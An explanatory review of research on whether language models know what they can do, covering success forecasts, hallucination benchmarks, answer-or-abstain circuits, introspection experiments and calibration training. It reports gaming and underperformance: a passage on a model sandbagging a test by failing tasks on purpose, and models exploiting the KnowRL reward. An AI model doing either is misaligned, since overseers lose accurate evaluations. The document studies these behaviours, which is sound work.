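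Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models to propose an answer and then estimate how likely it was to be true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The larger models judged their proposed answers well. Their predictions about whether they could answer were also useful, but poorly calibrated on kinds of task not included in that training. Since then, models have started to work as agents that write and run code over many steps. A failed attempt can waste hours or do damage, so an agent often needs to judge its chances of success before it starts.

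### Forecasts before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments to test how well models judge what they can do. In the first, they showed models 1,140 short Python tasks, asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude models from Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a task before estimating its chance of success. All three companies' models have changed considerably since, so current ones may behave differently.

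Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. More capable models did not generally make better forecasts, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and discrimination tended to improve. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

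*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in newer models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success after seeing only the task's description. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above the true success rate.

| Model | Easier set of tasks | Harder set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
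| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three, was the least overconfident. This may be partly because a stronger model has less room to overestimate itself. If two models both give every task a 70% chance of success, one that solves 60% of the tasks is overconfident by 10 points and one that solves 20% by 50 points, though neither can tell which tasks it will solve.

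### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts and learn from their mistakes. Each model played a software contractor who was offered nine programming tasks, one after another. Each task paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it submitted its code and learned the result. It could see the whole history when it considered the next offer.

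The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They adjusted the selection for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each of the nine offers could be solvable or unsolvable, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Each model went through every pattern once, so half of all offers were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every offer would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of $4.50 over nine offers.

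GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident. Their average forecast of success never fell to 50%, even though they could do only half the tasks and had instructions to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

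Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model ranks 100 offers by its confidence, 50 of them are solvable, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts the top 90, including all 50 solvable ones, it earns 50 − 40 = $10. If it uses the same ranking but accepts only the top 50, of which 35 are solvable, it earns 35 − 15 = $20.

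Given their forecasts, the models chose fairly rationally. For each level of past winnings, a model had a cut-off, and it nearly always accepted offers above it and declined offers below it. Barkan and colleagues used the cut-offs to work out how much the models minded losing. At the cut-off, accepting must be exactly as good as declining. Suppose a model that has won nothing so far has a cut-off of 70%, and give a gain of $1 a utility of 1. If u is the utility of losing $1, then

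0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u = 0

so u is about −2.3, and a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which partly made up for their inflated forecasts.

Overstated confidence could also explain these choices. A model that gave its chances as 70% but acted as if they were even would decline anything it rated below 70%, even if it weighed losses and gains equally. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions, but they take the close fit between stated confidence and decisions as evidence that the stated figures are reliable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models wrote the forecast and the decision on one line, with the forecast first, so some may simply have written a decision to match the number.

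### Forecasts during and after a task

The third experiment used 500 longer tasks, one of which failed for technical reasons. In each task, a model had to fix a reported problem in existing software. It could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two.

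All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a task, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve with familiarity. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination, or ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models improved their discrimination as they worked. Models that used extended reasoning forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

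Agents may be overconfident because their history contains many signs of progress, such as edited files and commands that ran without errors, whether or not their solution is right. Asking them to look for faults might counteract this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested agents that had already finished their work. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. The agents were usually best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs, though they remained overconfident. Such a prompt may lower an agent's confidence in good and bad work alike, so better calibration alone does not show that the agent is better at spotting its failures.

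An agent that makes many forecasts is also easy to overrate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that each forecast should be about the final outcome, because a long task can have several good next steps and it is often unclear whether a particular step was correct. It also warns against pooling forecasts from different stages of a task into one score. Suppose an agent's long attempts usually fail, and it lowers its confidence by a point after every step, whatever happens. The low, late forecasts then come mostly from failing attempts, so the pooled AUROC is above 0.5. But at any given step the agent states the same confidence for every attempt, so its forecasts don't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all tasks at the same step.

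Overconfidence would also hinder a model that tried to hide its abilities. Suppose it aims to score exactly 50 on a test of 100 tasks. It believes it can solve 90, so it fails 40 of those on purpose and attempts the other 50. If it can really solve only 60 of the 90, it will get about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues think such shortfalls would probably be detectable in the models they tested, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

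### Right, wrong and declined

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and declining to answer scores zero, so a model should answer whenever its credence is above 50%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best model in the original study, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8.

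A revised version came out in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a net score of 67 and 79% right answers. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Similar subtraction gives at least some limits for other models:

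| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | About 12% | About 9% |
| Gemini 4 | Revised | At most about 66% | Under 5% | At least about a third |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | About 24% | About 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | At most about 65% | At most about 21% | At least about 14% |

The limits for Gemini 4 are calculated from its *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or left unanswered. The two best Gemini 4 versions had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Neither had one of the three highest net scores, so neither can have scored above 64 or got more than about 66% of questions right. Gemini 4 therefore makes far fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2 but leaves many more questions unanswered. On the original version of the test, Artificial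 Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. GPT-6 Astra got fewer questions right, so it must also have got fewer wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 made about half as many errors as Claude Fable 5.1, mostly because it knew more of the answers rather than because it declined more often. Its hallucination rate was still about 57% (12 out of 21), compared with about 73% for its predecessor. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, but most models score lower on the revised one, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement. Models also don't seem to have memorised the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

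A low hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. The third-lowest rate on the revised test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can store relatively few facts. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless. The figures also do not show how many of the declined questions a model could have answered.

The same caution applies to a multilingual test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on the model, it answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2%, leaving about a third correct. The guide calls this well calibrated, but the model may have known some of the answers it withheld. In another test, it rejected false premises in questions 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

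Developers also choose their questions in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination in cases that users flagged. These cases help check whether a new model repeats errors that people noticed in older ones, but are less useful for finding confident errors that nobody noticed.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

Researchers have also looked inside models to find out why they answer when they should not, and part of the cause is how models recognise names. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model receives a question, a group of features that lead to replies such as "I can't answer that" is active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. Because a made-up name does not trigger that suppression, the model declines to answer. When the researchers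 artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model invented facts about a person who did not exist.

This mechanism could also produce errors without interference. A scientist's name may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data, yet the model may not have learned what the scientist's first paper was about. If the familiar name suppresses the refusal, the model will answer anyway.

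Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer a question or admit ignorance. Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that lead to an answer and subtracted the highest score among openings that lead to an admission of ignorance. The sign of this *margin*, positive for answering and negative for admitting ignorance, matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

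Half of the test questions were unanswerable. Some had no definite answer, some were about a passage that did not contain the answer, and others required several documents, one of which was missing. The margin was usually lower for the unanswerable questions than for the answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones. In those cases the models tended to answer, even though their internal computations contained information about the problem.

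The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, which are arranged in layers that process the text one after another. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour declining. Even when a model correctly declines, the running total favours answering until about 80% of the way through the layers.

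The researchers then strengthened each group of components by up to three times:

| Change to the model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen the components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen the components that favour declining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. Their effects differed at extreme settings. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated needless refusals, but some unanswerable questions still got answers even when the declining components were made a thousand times stronger.

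When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, not less. Flips from declining to answering (31.7%) were far more common than flips the other way (3.4%). This happened because the components add more to the margin for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so without them the models lose much of their ability to tell the two apart.

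The study covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Ren and colleagues found that models are generally better at recognising faulty questions than at recognising their own limits, so the findings about the circuit may not apply when a question is answerable but the model does not know the answer.

### Does a correct "I don't know" require introspection?

A library catalogue that returns "no results" reports a gap in its records correctly, but nobody would say that it introspects. A language model could be doing something similar. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspective:

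- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality.* This dependence does not run through the model's own earlier output, which anyone could read.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely turn the state directly into words.

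A model can reach a correct "I don't know" in several ways, and most of them fail at least one condition. If it declines because a question is worded like the unanswerable questions in its training, the reply is accurate but not grounded, since it would have been the same if the model had known the answer. Such cues can be informative, as Meng and colleagues' classifier separated unanswerable questions from others using only patterns of letters and words. If the model declines because its earlier attempts contradicted each other, the reply is grounded but not internal. Sonnet 3.5's growing caution over nine contracts was also grounded but not internal, to the extent that it came from the record of wins and losses.

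Name recognition comes closer. The experiment with artificially activated features showed that the refusal depends on an internal state, and the state affects the reply directly. But the last condition may still fail, because an unfamiliar name could lead straight to the words "I don't know" without the model representing anything like "I don't recognise this name".

Lindsey looked for evidence of introspection by planting a state in a model and checking whether the model reported it. In one case, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a control prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activity during a conversation "injects" the concept of capital letters. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected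 concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In the capital letters example, the model reported an injected thought before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from what it had written.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity earlier, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked the word against its own earlier state, not just against the text.

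These results suggest that models have some access to their own states, but Lindsey stresses that this access is very unreliable and that models still usually fail. The experiments also do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representations, and noticing an added concept is a different task from noticing that a fact is missing.

An accurate "I don't know" is useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, even if the model is relying on how the question is worded. But such a model will fail when the questions change and a familiar-sounding one requires information it lacks. A model that responds to its own lack of information is more likely to detect that it can't answer.

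### Training better judgement

Ordinary training by trial and error, like most tests, gives a model no reason to express doubt. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well, and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = result − (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. As with the Brier score alone, honesty pays best, and here its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance is worth 0.09, so the model also has a reason to give the best answer it can. The Brier penalty alone would not achieve this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

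Damani and colleagues found that this method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on question sets not used in training. Ordinary training made calibration worse. Since the model always gives an answer, the method does not lead it to withhold things it knows, and users can decide how much confidence to require. However, the method requires training questions with known answers.

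*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) rewards a model for judging its own abilities consistently. The model writes tasks that it judges feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight more times. The reward is the share of those eight verdicts that agree with the majority. If six verdicts are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75.

This rewards consistency, whether or not the verdicts are right. A model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum. Kale and Dhami did notice models exploiting the reward, by writing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, and added filters to remove such tasks. After 30 rounds of training, the results were as follows:

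| Model | Consistency in judging its own tasks | F1 score on outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

The largest gains that Kale and Dhami report, 28% and 12%, are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, they are about 9 and 7. The second column is the better test, because the first measures much the same thing that the training rewarded. The scores in the second column come from 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions that the models did not write. The F1 score combines precision, the share of questions labelled unanswerable that really are, with recall, the share of all unanswerable questions that the model finds. A program that labelled all 1,000 questions unanswerable would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 66.7%. That is better than the trained Llama model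 and only slightly worse than the trained Qwen model. The score also does not show how many answerable questions the models rejected, which is a serious omission given how often Cheng and colleagues' smaller model declined questions whose answers it knew.

A more drastic approach is to stop a model from learning most facts in the first place. For Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the trouble is that training teaches a model to recall facts even though its users may want it to rely on the documents they supply. They replaced most names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184" and trained small models from scratch, alongside ordinary models of the same size. They then gave both kinds of model passages from Wikipedia to answer from:

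| Questions | Ordinary model: score | Ordinary model: declined | Model trained without names: score | Model trained without names: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 79.6% | 13% | 84.2% | 20% |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 35.7% | 11% | 44.9% | 19% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 52.8% | 10% | 63.4% | 17% |

The models trained without names declined to answer more often and still scored higher. They were also better calibrated, and their advantage was larger when the passages did not contain the necessary evidence. However, they can recall almost nothing without a source, so they suit a system that always searches before it answers but not one that has to rely on its own memory. The largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained every model further on each kind of question, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large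 general-purpose system.

Nguyen and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small separate network to read the components of the commit-abstain circuit and decide whether the model should answer. This network made the right choice for 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and reduced the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. Half the questions were answerable, so these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%, and that most of the benefit came from avoiding needless refusals.

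On two new sets of questions, the improvement over the model's own margin shrank from about 12 points to about 7, but it appeared for all twelve models tested, including two larger ones. The network still had to learn from human-supplied labels, as Aijaz and colleagues' classifier did.
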